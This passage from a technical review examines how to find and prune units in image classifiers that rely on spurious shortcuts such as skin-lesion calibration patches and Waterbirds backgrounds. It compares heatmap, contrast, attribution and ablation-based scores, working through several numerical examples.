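| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 46% / 82% | 52% | 0.45 / 0.42 |
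| ViT-B/16, ISIC | 16% / 76% | 89% | 0.23 / 0.26 |
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 66% / 86% | 37% | 0.14 / 0.14 |

They conclude that DFR improves accuracy by combining units differently and doesn't really eliminate the shortcut. The first claim is well supported, since DFR did not single out high-scoring units for removal. The penalty drops units that add little to the others, so a lesion detector that duplicates another is as dispensable as a patch detector.

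The second part doesn't follow from the scores, because the average counts every remaining unit equally, whatever its new weight. Suppose a patch raises the activations of two units by 2 each, and both have a $v_i$ (benign head weight minus malignant) of 0.8. Together they move the output 3.2 towards benign. If DFR changes one of these values to −0.8, the two effects cancel and the response is zero, although both units remain and the average score is the same. Testing whether the shortcut has gone requires adding patches to images and measuring the change in output.

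PruSC, Le and colleagues' earlier pruning method, reached almost the same worst-group accuracy on ISIC as DFR, 73%, but reduced the average score to 0.18. The average score is therefore a poor guide to worst-group accuracy. PruSC also prunes earlier layers, which changes the heatmaps of the remaining units and may explain part of the lower score.

DFR's accuracy gains on ISIC also warrant some caution, because the ResNet-18's accuracy over all test images fell from 85% to 79%. If accuracy was at least 71% in both malignant groups, accuracy on benign images must have dropped from about 95% to roughly 81% or less.

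The balanced set may also have introduced a new shortcut. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, the patches in benign images were real, while those in malignant images were pasted in. Before DFR, a ResNet-50 correctly classified 65.0% of malignant images with a patch and 64.4% of those without one. After DFR, those figures rose to 98.6% and 85.8%. One possible explanation for the wider gap is that the new head learned to treat signs of pasting as evidence of malignancy.

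### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides the image into squares (16 × 16 pixels each in ViT-B/16) and represents each square by a list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called *attention* updates each square's list using information from all the others. By the penultimate layer, a unit may combine evidence from the whole image.

Le and colleagues found no clear patch units in ViT-B/16. Its units scored between about 0.1 and 0.4 on ISIC, so a cut-off of 0.7 would select none of them. The network's worst-group accuracy was 16%, well below the ResNet-18's 37%, which suggests that it still relied on patches. In one example, four of the twelve attention heads in one layer strongly linked a square on the lesion to the calibration patch, so lesion and patch information can mix before the penultimate layer.

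They suggest that attention spreads the heatmaps across the image, which lowers the scores. This is plausible for ISIC, where the patch is small, but it doesn't explain Waterbirds, where the mask covers the background. If the background fills 70% of an image, an evenly spread heatmap would score 0.7, but the average score was 0.14. Either the heat was concentrated on the birds, or many heatmaps were empty and counted as zero. Grad-CAM is also less trustworthy for transformers, because a unit can depend on different positions to different degrees.

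### Keeping the bird units and retraining the head

An earlier study used a different type of heatmap and a larger share of the units. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, worked with three pretrained networks that they did not fine-tune on Waterbirds. They used integrated gradients to attribute each penultimate unit to the pixels, and a segmentation model to outline the birds. If $h_i(p)$ is the attribution of unit $i$ to pixel $p$, the score for one image is

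$$s_i = \operatorname*{mean}_{p\,\in\,\text{bird}} |h_i(p)| \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{p\,\in\,\text{background}} |h_i(p)|$$

They averaged this over the training images. They called the result "spuriousness", but a high value means that the bird drives the unit more strongly than the background does, so high-scoring units are core units. They kept the $N$ highest-scoring units and trained a new head on the ordinary training set, in which 95% of the backgrounds match the bird.

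The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with $N$ in brackets. The "upper bound" is the accuracy of heads trained on some test images, where backgrounds are balanced, and evaluated on others. The rotated units are explained below.

| Network | All units | Highest-scoring units | Highest-scoring rotated units | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.2 | 67.7 (100) | 55.8 (300) | 82.9 |
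| RegNetY | 83.5 | 88.0 (350) | 85.6 (350) | 94.1 |
| DINOv2 | 88.5 | 79.8 (100) | 76.6 (100) | 94.6 |

For ResNet-50, keeping 100 of the 2,048 units closed about a third of the distance to the upper bound. Overall accuracy rose as well, from 83.1% to 88.0%. RegNetY, another convolutional network, also improved.

Like the raw activation contrast and RAD, however, the score favours units with large activations.

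### The rotation test

Darbinyan and colleagues tested whether these gains depend on the individual units or whether any small set of inputs to the head would do as well. They applied a random rotation like the one in Network Dissection, which mixes all the units without losing information, then computed heatmap scores for the rotated units and again kept the highest. For ResNet-50, the rotated units gave clearly worse results than the original units at every $N$ up to 250. The separation between bird and background therefore lies partly in the individual units, and having fewer inputs does not explain the gain. For RegNetY, 350 rotated units still beat the full set by 2.1 points, so perhaps half of its 4.5-point gain does not depend on the individual units, though the results vary by one or two points between runs.

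DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained without labels. Keeping only its 100 highest-scoring units lowered worst-group accuracy by almost 9 points, and rotation made only a small further difference. The scores also varied less between units than in ResNet-50. Keeping 700 units, nearly all of them, brought accuracy back to 88.6%.

But DINOv2 does represent birds and backgrounds separately, though not in single units. Darbinyan and colleagues trained a linear autoencoder to split the activations into a part that predicts the bird, a part that predicts the background, and a remainder. They used group labels and balanced the groups by repeating images from the smaller ones. A head trained on the bird part alone reached 93.5% accuracy on the worst group.

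So both transformers lacked the kind of units the method needs. Integrated gradients does not use Grad-CAM's single weight per channel, so that flaw cannot explain the DINOv2 result. The training might explain it, since DINOv2 learned without labels, unlike the two convolutional networks. Larger components may be better candidates for pruning in transformers because, as described earlier, replacing ten components linked to location with their mean values improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in every model tested.

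### Why are the gains small?

DFR and the upper bounds both show that a head trained on balanced data can do much better with the same units, so a lack of core features is not the reason.

Mixed units are a more likely cause. The bird part of ResNet-50's autoencoder reached 78.7%, 11 points more than the best 100 units, although some of that advantage may come from the group labels. Heatmaps can also hide the mixing. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* describes units that focus on the lesion when it is alone but on the patch when one is present. Suppose such a unit's activation peaks at 1 on the lesion and 4 on the patch, and the heatmap shows only activations above half the maximum. The heatmap will show only the patch, but pruning the unit will also remove its response to the lesion.

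The choice of cut-off matters less, at least for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. Darbinyan and colleagues tried many values of $N$ and found that the gain lasted up to about 260 units, though no selection came close to the upper bound. On ISIC, Le and colleagues report results only for a cut-off of 0.7, so a lower one might have caught more patch units, but also more mixed ones.

Heatmaps can also be wrong about what a unit detects. Le and colleagues show a unit that scored low because its heat barely overlapped the patch, although to a human observer it seems to follow the patch's edge. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested pixel attributions, including integrated gradients, on models known to rely or not rely on a shortcut. They checked each model's reliance by adding the shortcut to images and counting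 how often the prediction changed to the associated class. The attributions sometimes indicated reliance where there was none, and they worked less well for a blurred background than for a visible tag. These attributions explained class outputs, so error rates for single units may differ.

The score also ignores head weights, so the rule may prune units that barely affect the output and keep others through which the patch strongly affects it. This could explain at most part of why pruning alone did so little on ISIC, because fine-tuning the head replaces the old weights and pruning still added only 5 points.

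The published ISIC results don't distinguish mixed units from misleading heatmaps. Contrastive attribution with paired images could, because it would show how much of the response to the patch passes through units with high, middling and low scores. A large share in the low-scoring units would suggest misleading heatmaps, while a large share in the middling units would suggest mixed units or detectors that respond to only some of the patches.

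## Why do the criteria rank the same units differently?

The head only adds up its units' contributions, so the patch's effect on the output can be split exactly among the penultimate units. Take a pair of images that differ only in the patch. For each of them, the output $d$ (the benign logit minus the malignant one) is a constant plus the sum of $v_i a_i$. Subtracting one from the other cancels the constant, and averaging over all pairs gives

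$$R = \sum_i v_i\,\Delta_i$$

where $\Delta_i$ is unit $i$'s paired activation contrast. Replacing a unit's activation with any constant deletes its own term and leaves the others alone. The term $v_i\Delta_i$ is therefore the unit's causal effect $E$, and the effect of removing several units is the sum of their terms. The same holds for a single class logit, with $w_{c,i}$ in place of $v_i$.

Each score uses a different part of this term. Activation contrast ranks units by $\Delta_i$ and omits the weight. Mask overlap omits both the weight and the size of the change, since it records only whether a unit is active at each pixel. Plain attribution includes the weight but multiplies it by the activation with the patch present, not by the change. Contrastive attribution uses the whole term, so it is exact in this layer.

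Plain and contrastive attribution differ only in the reference they compare activations with. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which scores units by the difference between their activations and a reference that the user chooses. In a linear layer, the score is the weight times that difference. The paper points out that gradient times input implicitly uses a reference of zero. If the reference is instead the same image without its patch, the score becomes $v_i\Delta_i$.

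### Four units, four rankings

Suppose four penultimate units have the following average activations. Unit D detects a feature of benign lesions and ignores the patch.

| Unit | Activation without patch | Activation with patch | Contrast $\Delta_i$ | $v_i$ | IoU with patch | $v_i a_i$ with patch | $v_i\Delta_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
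| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| D | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 2.00 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 1.75, which is how far the patch moves the output towards benign. Removing A cuts this effect by 9%, B by 69%, C by 23% and D by 0%. The next table shows how much of the effect disappears when one prunes from the top of each ranking.

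| Score | Ranking | One unit pruned | Two units pruned | Three units pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation contrast | A, B, C, D | 9% | 77% | 100% |
| Mask overlap | A, C, B, D | 9% | 31% | 100% |
| Plain attribution | D, B, C, A | 0% | 69% | 91% |
| Contrastive attribution | B, C, A, D | 69% | 91% | 100% |

Unit A has the largest contrast and the best overlap, so it looks like a perfect patch detector, but the head gives it little weight. Contrast ranks A above B because A's contrast is three times as large, even though B's weight is 24 times A's. If the four weights were similar, contrast would give nearly the right order. The two scores should therefore disagree most when the head's weights are very uneven, as in a head fitted by DFR, which sets many weights to exactly zero.

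The rankings also look more alike as more units are pruned. Pruning three units removes the whole effect whether they are chosen by contrast, mask overlap or contrastive attribution. An experiment that prunes this many or more can therefore miss a large difference between scores that would show up after one or two units.

Plain attribution ranks D first, just as it ranked the lesion-border unit first in the earlier example. Setting D to zero lowers $d$ by 2.0 on images with a patch, compared with 1.8 for B. A search for the unit whose removal most improves accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch might therefore choose D, even though the patch would still move the output by 1.75 after D is removed.

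### What it costs to remove unit B

Unit B has an average activation of 0.5 on images without a patch, so setting it to zero lowers $d$ by 0.6. The four units together contribute 2.66 to $d$ on these images. If the constant term is −2.3, pruning B lowers $d$ from 0.36 to −0.24, and the classifier labels a typical benign lesion as malignant.

Fixing B at 0.5 instead avoids this shift and removes just as much of the patch's effect. It is the same as deleting the weight and adding 0.6 to the constant. But B may also help distinguish benign from malignant lesions when there is no patch. Suppose its activation without a patch is 1.0 on benign lesions and 0 on malignant ones, with equal numbers of each. B then contributes 1.2 to the difference in $d$ between the classes, and fixing its activation removes that contribution too. The patch pairs don't show this loss. One can measure it by multiplying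 $v_i$ by the difference in the unit's mean activation between benign and malignant lesions, using only images without a patch.

Removing a shortcut can also eliminate some correct answers that depended on it. Singla and colleagues show a photograph in which most of a matchstick lies outside the frame, but the flame, a spurious feature, leads the network to the right class. They also compared images that the network wrongly assigned to a class with those it assigned correctly. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images had higher spurious activations and lower core activations, which suggests that the spurious features caused the errors. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, so the spurious features probably helped. They advise against removing spurious features completely without checking the effect on each class.

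### Units that work against the patch

All the contributions so far were zero or positive. A unit E whose activation rises from 0 to 1.0 with the patch and whose $v_i$ is −0.5 would contribute −0.5, reducing the patch's total effect from 1.75 to 1.25. Activation contrast gives E the same rank as B, but pruning E would raise the effect back to 1.75.

As with plain attribution, the ranking should therefore keep the sign, but pruning then needs a stopping point. Pruning B alone leaves an effect of 0.05. Also pruning A and C, which both have positive scores, leaves an effect of −0.5, so the patch now moves the output towards malignant. The contributions of the pruned units should add up to about $R$, which need not mean pruning every unit with a positive score.

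### When removing either unit changes nothing

This arithmetic works because the head is linear. Units in an earlier layer affect the output through later units that switch off at zero, so the effect of one unit can depend on another.

Suppose unit $u_1$ detects the patch's colour and $u_2$ its edge. Both have an activation of 0 without a patch and 1 with one. They suppress a bare-skin unit in the penultimate layer, $h = \max(0,\, 1 - u_1 - u_2)$, which has a $v_i$ of −1. Apart from a constant, the output is then

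$$1 - h = \min(1,\; u_1 + u_2)$$

The patch raises the output from 0 to 1. With the patch present, $u_1 + u_2$ is 2, but the output levels off once the sum reaches 1, so the gradient and gradient times activation are zero for both units. Removing either unit lowers the sum to 1 and leaves the output unchanged. Only removing both eliminates the patch's effect. Shrikumar and colleagues use the same small network to show that gradients and single removals underestimate units whose effect has saturated.

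Integrated gradients does give both units credit. As it scales their activations up from zero along a straight path, the output rises for the first half and then stays flat, so each unit scores 0.5. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proved in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that, among single-path methods, only the one that uses a straight path always gives interchangeable units equal scores.

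But removing either unit alone has an effect of 0, not 0.5. No pair of scores can match both the single and joint removals, because both scores would have to be 0 and also add up to 1. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) makes this point about attribution in general. In a linear model, one score per feature can predict the effect of removing any subset, but where features interact, it can fail for either single features or pairs.

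Scoring the penultimate layer avoids the problem, since $h$ gets a contrast of −1 and a contribution of exactly 1. However, setting $h$ to zero has the drawback described earlier for the bare-skin unit. Pruning $u_1$ and $u_2$ instead leaves $h$ active on all images, as if none had a patch. So it can make sense to prune the earlier layer even though its units are harder to rank.

### The same scores from three different circuits

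Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three ways in which components can combine. Any one input is enough to produce the output of an OR gate, an AND gate needs all of its inputs, and each input to an ADDER gate adds its own share. One can test an input by *removal*, which sets it to its patch-free activation in an image with a patch, or by *insertion*, which sets it to its patch activation in an image without one. The table applies both tests to two units whose activations go from 0 to 1 when the patch is added.

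| Output | Effect of removing one unit | Effect of inserting one unit | Effect of removing both | Integrated gradients, each unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: $\min(1,\, u_1+u_2)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ADDER: $(u_1+u_2)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AND: $\max(0,\, u_1+u_2-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients gives the same scores in all three cases, yet pruning one unit removes none of the patch's effect in the first, half in the second and all of it in the third. In these cases, a gradient computed on the image with the patch gives the same values as the removal test, and one computed on the image without the patch gives the same values as the insertion test. Using both gradients finds the units in every case and shows how they combine, but requires a second backward pass.

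Chen and colleagues used this idea to sort the connections between components of GPT-2 small, a language model. They labelled a connection OR if only insertion found it, AND if only removal did, and ADDER if both did. Removing one OR connection barely changed the output, and removing two ADDER connections changed it much more than removing one. The OR result follows partly from the labelling, because a connection was labelled OR only if removal had failed to find it. A more informative result is that the inputs of an OR gate nearly always performed the same function, as one would expect of backups, while those of an AND gate usually performed different ones. The ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, so in this model and task most of the effect may come from the kind of gate for which single scores work well.

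Their analysis also suggests that disabling a circuit with as few cuts as possible requires cutting every input of its OR and ADDER gates but only one input of each AND gate. If an AND gate combines a patch detector with a lesion detector, one can prune the patch detector and keep the lesion detector.

Integrated gradients can be more seriously wrong for an AND gate with unequal inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function $\min(u_1, u_2)$ with activations that rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3. The first unit is smaller all along the path, so it gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0. The second unit scores the same as a unit the network never uses, even though setting it to zero reduces the output to 0. Shapley values, which average a unit's effect over every order of adding the units, give each 0.5, but there are far too many orders to compute this exactly for a whole layer.

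### Units that escape contrast or appear only after pruning

Redundant units have large contrasts, so contrast can find units that single ablation misses. The reverse can also happen. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) describes two units that are each unrelated to the class but jointly determine it, because the class depends on whether their activations match. In a version of this example with patches, each unit is active on half of the images with a patch and half of those without, but the two match only when a patch is present. Both contrasts are then zero, but if a later layer detects the match, setting either unit to zero removes the patch's average effect. This example is constructed, and it cannot arise between penultimate units and a linear head.

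The criteria can also miss backup units. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) separates *overdetermination*, where several causes are each sufficient, from *preemption*, where one cause keeps another from acting. Its examples of preemption come from language models, where some attention heads take over when others stop working. If a classifier has a similar unit that is inactive while the main patch detector works, that unit's contrast, mask overlap and attribution are all zero. Finding it requires pruning the main detector and computing the scores again. Units in the same layer can't replace each other in this way, because none of them receives input from another.

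### How curved responses distort gradient scores

Even for single units, a gradient can be wrong by an amount that changes the ranking. Let $\delta_i$ be the change in unit $i$'s activation. A second-order expansion of the change in output is

$$\sum_i \frac{\partial d}{\partial a_i}\,\delta_i \;+\; \tfrac12\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 d}{\partial a_i^2}\,\delta_i^2 \;+\; \sum_{i<j} \frac{\partial^2 d}{\partial a_i\,\partial a_j}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j$$

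The first sum is the gradient estimate, the second corrects each unit separately, and the third covers pairs.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) studies the second sum in language models by comparing gradient estimates with the true effect of swapping one component's activation for its value on a slightly different input. Their rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) ranged from 0.35 to 0.72. In GPT-2, the gradient underestimated one attention head's effect by a factor of 4.4, which moved it from 7th place to 27th. Adding the second-order term brought it up to 12th.

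Most of the error came from the layers after the component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. It is therefore hard to judge whether a unit's gradient score is reliable by inspecting only the unit's own response. This may not hold for image classifiers, which often use piecewise-linear activation functions that have sharp bends instead of smooth curves.

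Zhang and Wang's correction leaves out the third sum, which can account for the whole change in output. Take a smooth version of the OR gate, $u_1 + u_2 - u_1u_2$. When both activations are 1, the gradients and the single-unit corrections are zero. The mixed derivative is −1, so the third sum for removing both units is −1 × (−1) × (−1) = −1, exactly the change in output. But a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs, and if three units were interchangeable, the mixed derivative would be zero for every pair of them. With the hard limit $\min(1, u_1+u_2)$, the mixed derivative is zero even for two units on an image with a patch.

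A signed score close to zero can also be the sum of two large opposing effects. Suppose a unit is estimated to raise $d$ by 3.0 along one route and lower it by 2.9 along another, for a total of 0.1. If the first route has nearly levelled off and its true effect is only 1.5, the unit actually lowers $d$ by 1.4. *AtP* (2024) reports such false negatives in language models and reduces them by dropping random parts of the gradient on the backward pass, so that opposing routes do not always cancel.

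### Testing the units as a set

For earlier layers, adding up individual scores does not reliably predict the combined effect of a set of units. Ablating all the selected units together and measuring the remaining response, $R_{-S}$, tests that effect directly.

If the remaining response is large, the ranking has missed units that contribute to it. *AtP* describes a way to look for missed components by intervening on random subsets of those with low scores. For patches, one could keep the selected units ablated and give a random half of the others their activations from the patch-free version of the same image. This disturbs the network less than setting half a layer to zero. A random half contains both members of a redundant pair about a quarter of the time, so the chance that none of 20 random halves contains both is about 0.3%. With three interchangeable units, the chance that none contains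 all three is about 7%. The subsets that reduce the patch's effect then help narrow down which units the ranking missed.

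## Do units that respond strongly to a feature matter when they are removed?

A unit can respond strongly to a patch but barely affect the output, like the invented units in the previous section. To see how often this happens in trained networks, several studies removed units and compared the damage with how strongly the units had responded. Most of these studies looked at units that respond to a class rather than a shortcut, so their results apply only indirectly to patch detectors.

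### Class selectivity and the test loss

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested three networks: a small fully connected one that reads handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional one that sorts small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each unit they computed a *class selectivity index* from the test images:

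$$\text{SI}_i = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activation on all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit equally active on every class and 1 for a unit active on only one. They then set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the test loss rose.

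Selectivity poorly predicted how much damage removing a unit caused. The Spearman correlation between selectivity and damage, which compares their rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.095 on MNIST and −0.428 on CIFAR-10. Selective units in the CIFAR-10 networks therefore tended to matter less than unselective ones. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others.

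The early layers produced nearly all of the negative correlation on CIFAR-10, and the later layers showed no relationship. Pooling the layers may also have contributed, because selectivity increased with depth while ablations did more damage in early layers. The pooled units could therefore show a negative correlation even if selectivity and damage were unrelated within each layer. For pruning near the head, the lack of a relationship in later layers is more relevant than the correlation of −0.428.

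The index's numerator has the same form as an activation contrast, with a class in place of the artifact. Neither measure accounts for what later layers do with the unit, and the index, like the standardised contrasts, also leaves out the scale of the activations. Applied to patches, the index would give units A, B and C from the previous section scores of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.80, placing unit B third even though it accounts for 69% of the patch's effect.

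Morcos and colleagues repeated the tests with mutual information, which can also be high for a unit that carries information about several classes. It was also generally a poor predictor of how much removing a unit mattered, though the two were somewhat related in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 networks.

They also found that when they ablated many units of a CIFAR-10 network, setting the units to their mean did more damage than setting them to zero. One possible reason is that many units are usually at or near zero, so they rarely take their mean value. So although the patch-free mean is the safer replacement in the penultimate layer, it makes sense to try both the mean and zero in earlier layers.

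### Accuracy on a single class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) reached a different conclusion in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* by looking at each class separately. They used AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained on either ImageNet or Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

One unit in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in this layer, removing just that unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

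The worst result out of 365 classes will look somewhat bad by chance alone. Each class had 200 validation images. If removing a unit corrected about four of them and spoiled about four others at random, the net change for a class would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, and the worst-hit class would lose around 4. Losses above 10 points are too large for this to explain. Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of units instead of single units, and the worst-hit class lost less.

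They then removed several units in a row, each time choosing the one whose removal lowered a given class's accuracy most. Removing five units lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. A class can therefore depend heavily on a few units. Because they selected the units by this drop in accuracy, the result does not show that one could find them from their responses. If they used the same images to choose the units and measure the loss, the figures are also somewhat too high.

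Comparing how selective units are with the damage caused by removing them is a better test of whether strong responses matter. Removing a more selective unit tended to lower accuracy more on the worst-hit class but less overall. Removing units that overlapped well with the mask of a visual concept also tended to lower accuracy more on the worst-hit class, though this relationship was weaker.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple model to predict, from a unit's responses, which class would lose the most accuracy if the unit were removed. The model was right for about 38% of units from two networks that it had not seen, whether it used class selectivity or mask overlap, compared with 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes. A unit's responses therefore help considerably in predicting which class its removal will hurt most, but the predictions were still wrong for most units.

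### Why overall accuracy hides selective units

Setting a unit to zero changes nothing on an image where it is already zero. If a unit is active on only one of 365 equally common classes, removing it can lower overall accuracy by at most 1/365, or 0.27 percentage points, even if the classifier then gets every image in that class wrong. An unselective unit is active on all the classes, so removing it can affect the prediction for any image. Overall accuracy therefore makes selective units look unimportant. In the bed example, youth hostels and bedrooms lost 38 points between them, but this is only 0.10 points averaged over all 365 classes.

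This probably accounts for much of the disagreement, but not all of it. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so removing a unit that serves one of them could still lower overall accuracy by up to 10 points. Morcos and colleagues also measured the loss, which can reflect changes too small to alter a prediction, and still found no relationship in the later layers.

Redundancy between units may explain part of the rest, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020) suggest in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*. They cite Amjad and colleagues, who also found that removing selective units one at a time had little effect, but selectivity appeared beneficial when they removed many units together.

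Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, removed units cumulatively from ten ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. In each of the network's four successive blocks of layers, they compared the accuracy lost by removing the most class-selective units first with that lost by removing units in random order. Random removal reduced accuracy more in the first three blocks, but removing the most selective units first reduced it more in the last.

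This fits the role of the last block, which must supply the head with class information. It also suggests that the layer matters as much as the score. A ranking by response that works in the last block may do worse than chance in earlier blocks.

Ranadive and colleagues suggest why a network might contain selective units that it hardly needs. In the first three blocks, selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training data), then fell over the next few. Removing selective units did more damage during this early phase than later. Suppressing selectivity from the start of training reduced final accuracy, but suppressing it only after the first epoch left accuracy almost normal. They conclude that selective units in the early and middle layers of a finished network are left over from early training. A patch detector might also remain after the network no longer needs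 it, but these experiments did not involve shortcuts.

### Changing selectivity during training

Ablation tests what happens when a trained network loses a unit that it learned to work with. It can't show whether the network needed to develop such units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} - \alpha\,\overline{\text{SI}}$$

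$L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\overline{\text{SI}}$ is the selectivity index averaged over each layer's units and then over the layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. They trained 20 networks for each setting. The table gives the results of reducing selectivity.

| Network and dataset | Reduction in mean selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
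|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 times | 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 times | no significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times | none |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times | about −2 points |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | 5 times | −0.5 points |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | 10 times | about −1 point |

Rewarding selectivity, by contrast, significantly lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy even at the weakest setting, and the strongest setting reduced it to about 25%.

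A network could avoid the penalty by spreading the same selectivity over combinations of units. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. These generally also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the networks had not simply shifted their selectivity from single units to combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the highest selectivity they found was about the same at every penalty strength. Single units near the head can therefore become less selective while their combinations still separate the classes just as well.

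These experiments show that a network can classify well without selective units, but not which units an ordinary network uses. A network trained without the penalty may depend on its bed detector even though another network could classify well without one. The exception in the last layers is a reason for caution about shortcuts. A classifier whose individual units respond only weakly to patches may still rely on patches through a combination of units, as may have happened in the ViT-B/16 with no clear patch units.

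### Units labelled "fishing" and units labelled "pink"

The satellite-image experiment at the start of this report tested a different kind of response, a verbal label for what activates the unit. As *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* describes, one model captions the images that activate a unit most, and a language model summarises the captions into several candidate labels. An image generator then draws pictures for each candidate, and the final choice depends on how strongly the pictures activate the unit and how closely they resemble the original images.

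In one layer of a classifier trained on the EuroSAT dataset, 853 of the 2,048 units were "fishing" units, and removing them changed no class's accuracy. Another 609 units had labels that mentioned pink or purple, and removing those lowered average accuracy from 95.26% to 24.33%. Accuracy fell to zero on forest, herbaceous vegetation, industrial areas, pasture, residential areas, and seas and lakes. It fell from 90.8% to 18.8% on permanent crops, from 96% to 62% on highways, from 92.8% to 76% on rivers, and from 95% to 88.3% on annual crops.

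There are several possible reasons why the "fishing" units had no effect:

- *The label may be wrong.* The images used for labelling included ImageNet and Broden, the collection behind Network Dissection, as well as EuroSAT. A unit could get its label from photographs of anglers that the classifier would never see in use. But a wrong label explains only the odd name. Whatever these units detect, removing them made no difference.
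- *Other units may do the same job.* The experiment removed all 853 units at once, so they could not replace one another, and any backups would have to be among the remaining 1,195. Backups would rarely be so exact that accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places in all ten classes. The published percentages fit a test set of 5,400 images, so even one extra error in a class would have shown.
- *The units may be inactive on satellite images.* This explanation, mentioned earlier, fits the result best. Recording their activations on EuroSAT images would settle the question.

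The paper takes the large effect of removing the pink and purple units as evidence that the classifier relies on colours unrelated to the task. The result shows that the classifier's accuracy depends on these units, but not that it depends on their response to pink. Accuracy on six classes fell to exactly zero, although random guessing among ten classes would get about a tenth of their images right. The pruned network must have almost stopped predicting those classes, which suggests that zeroing so many active units shifted the class scores. Setting the units to their mean activations would remove much of this shift, and removing 609 random units would show how much of the damage depends on the label. The paper reports neither test for this classifier.

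It does compare against random pruning for a second network, a ResNet-18 that turns aerial photographs into lists of numbers from which a separate classifier predicts land cover. The researchers pruned the units whose labels resembled no other unit's, one layer at a time, and retrained the separate classifier. Accuracy was 71.63% without pruning and between 71.07% and 72.04% after it, depending on the layer. With random pruning, it was between 68.96% and 70.99%. Pruning by label was better in every layer, by 0.8 to 2.6 points, so the labels contain some information about which units can be removed with little loss of accuracy.

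### Selecting units with a mask and then intervening

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of changing units, though in image generators, which turn random numbers into pictures, instead of classifiers. They first segmented the generated pictures and used IoU to find object classes, such as trees, that some units matched closely. Because a matching unit need not cause the object to appear, they then searched for sets of units with a large causal effect. They forced the units in each set to zero or to a high value and measured how many pixels of the object disappeared or appeared.

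In a model that generates images of conference rooms, removing 20 of 512 units eliminated most of the pixels showing people, curtains or windows. Removing 20 units for tables or chairs made those objects smaller or sparser but seldom eliminated them. Forcing 20 door-producing units to activate added doors to buildings but not to the sky or trees, so later layers can override a unit's effect.

They also looked for units that produce visual flaws. In about ten minutes, a person picked out 20 units by inspecting the ten pictures that activated each unit most. The researchers then compared generated pictures with real photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when the two sets are more alike. Removing the 20 chosen units lowered the distance from 43.16 to 27.14, while removing 20 random units gave 43.17. In this case, removing units chosen by their responses had a large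 effect.

This test was more likely to succeed than a similar test in a classifier, for two reasons. Bau and colleagues measured the effect on pictures that strongly activated the chosen units, so removing those units could change the result. A generator's units also help to draw the part of the picture where they are active, whereas a classifier can detect a patch without using it in its prediction.

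### From classes to artifacts

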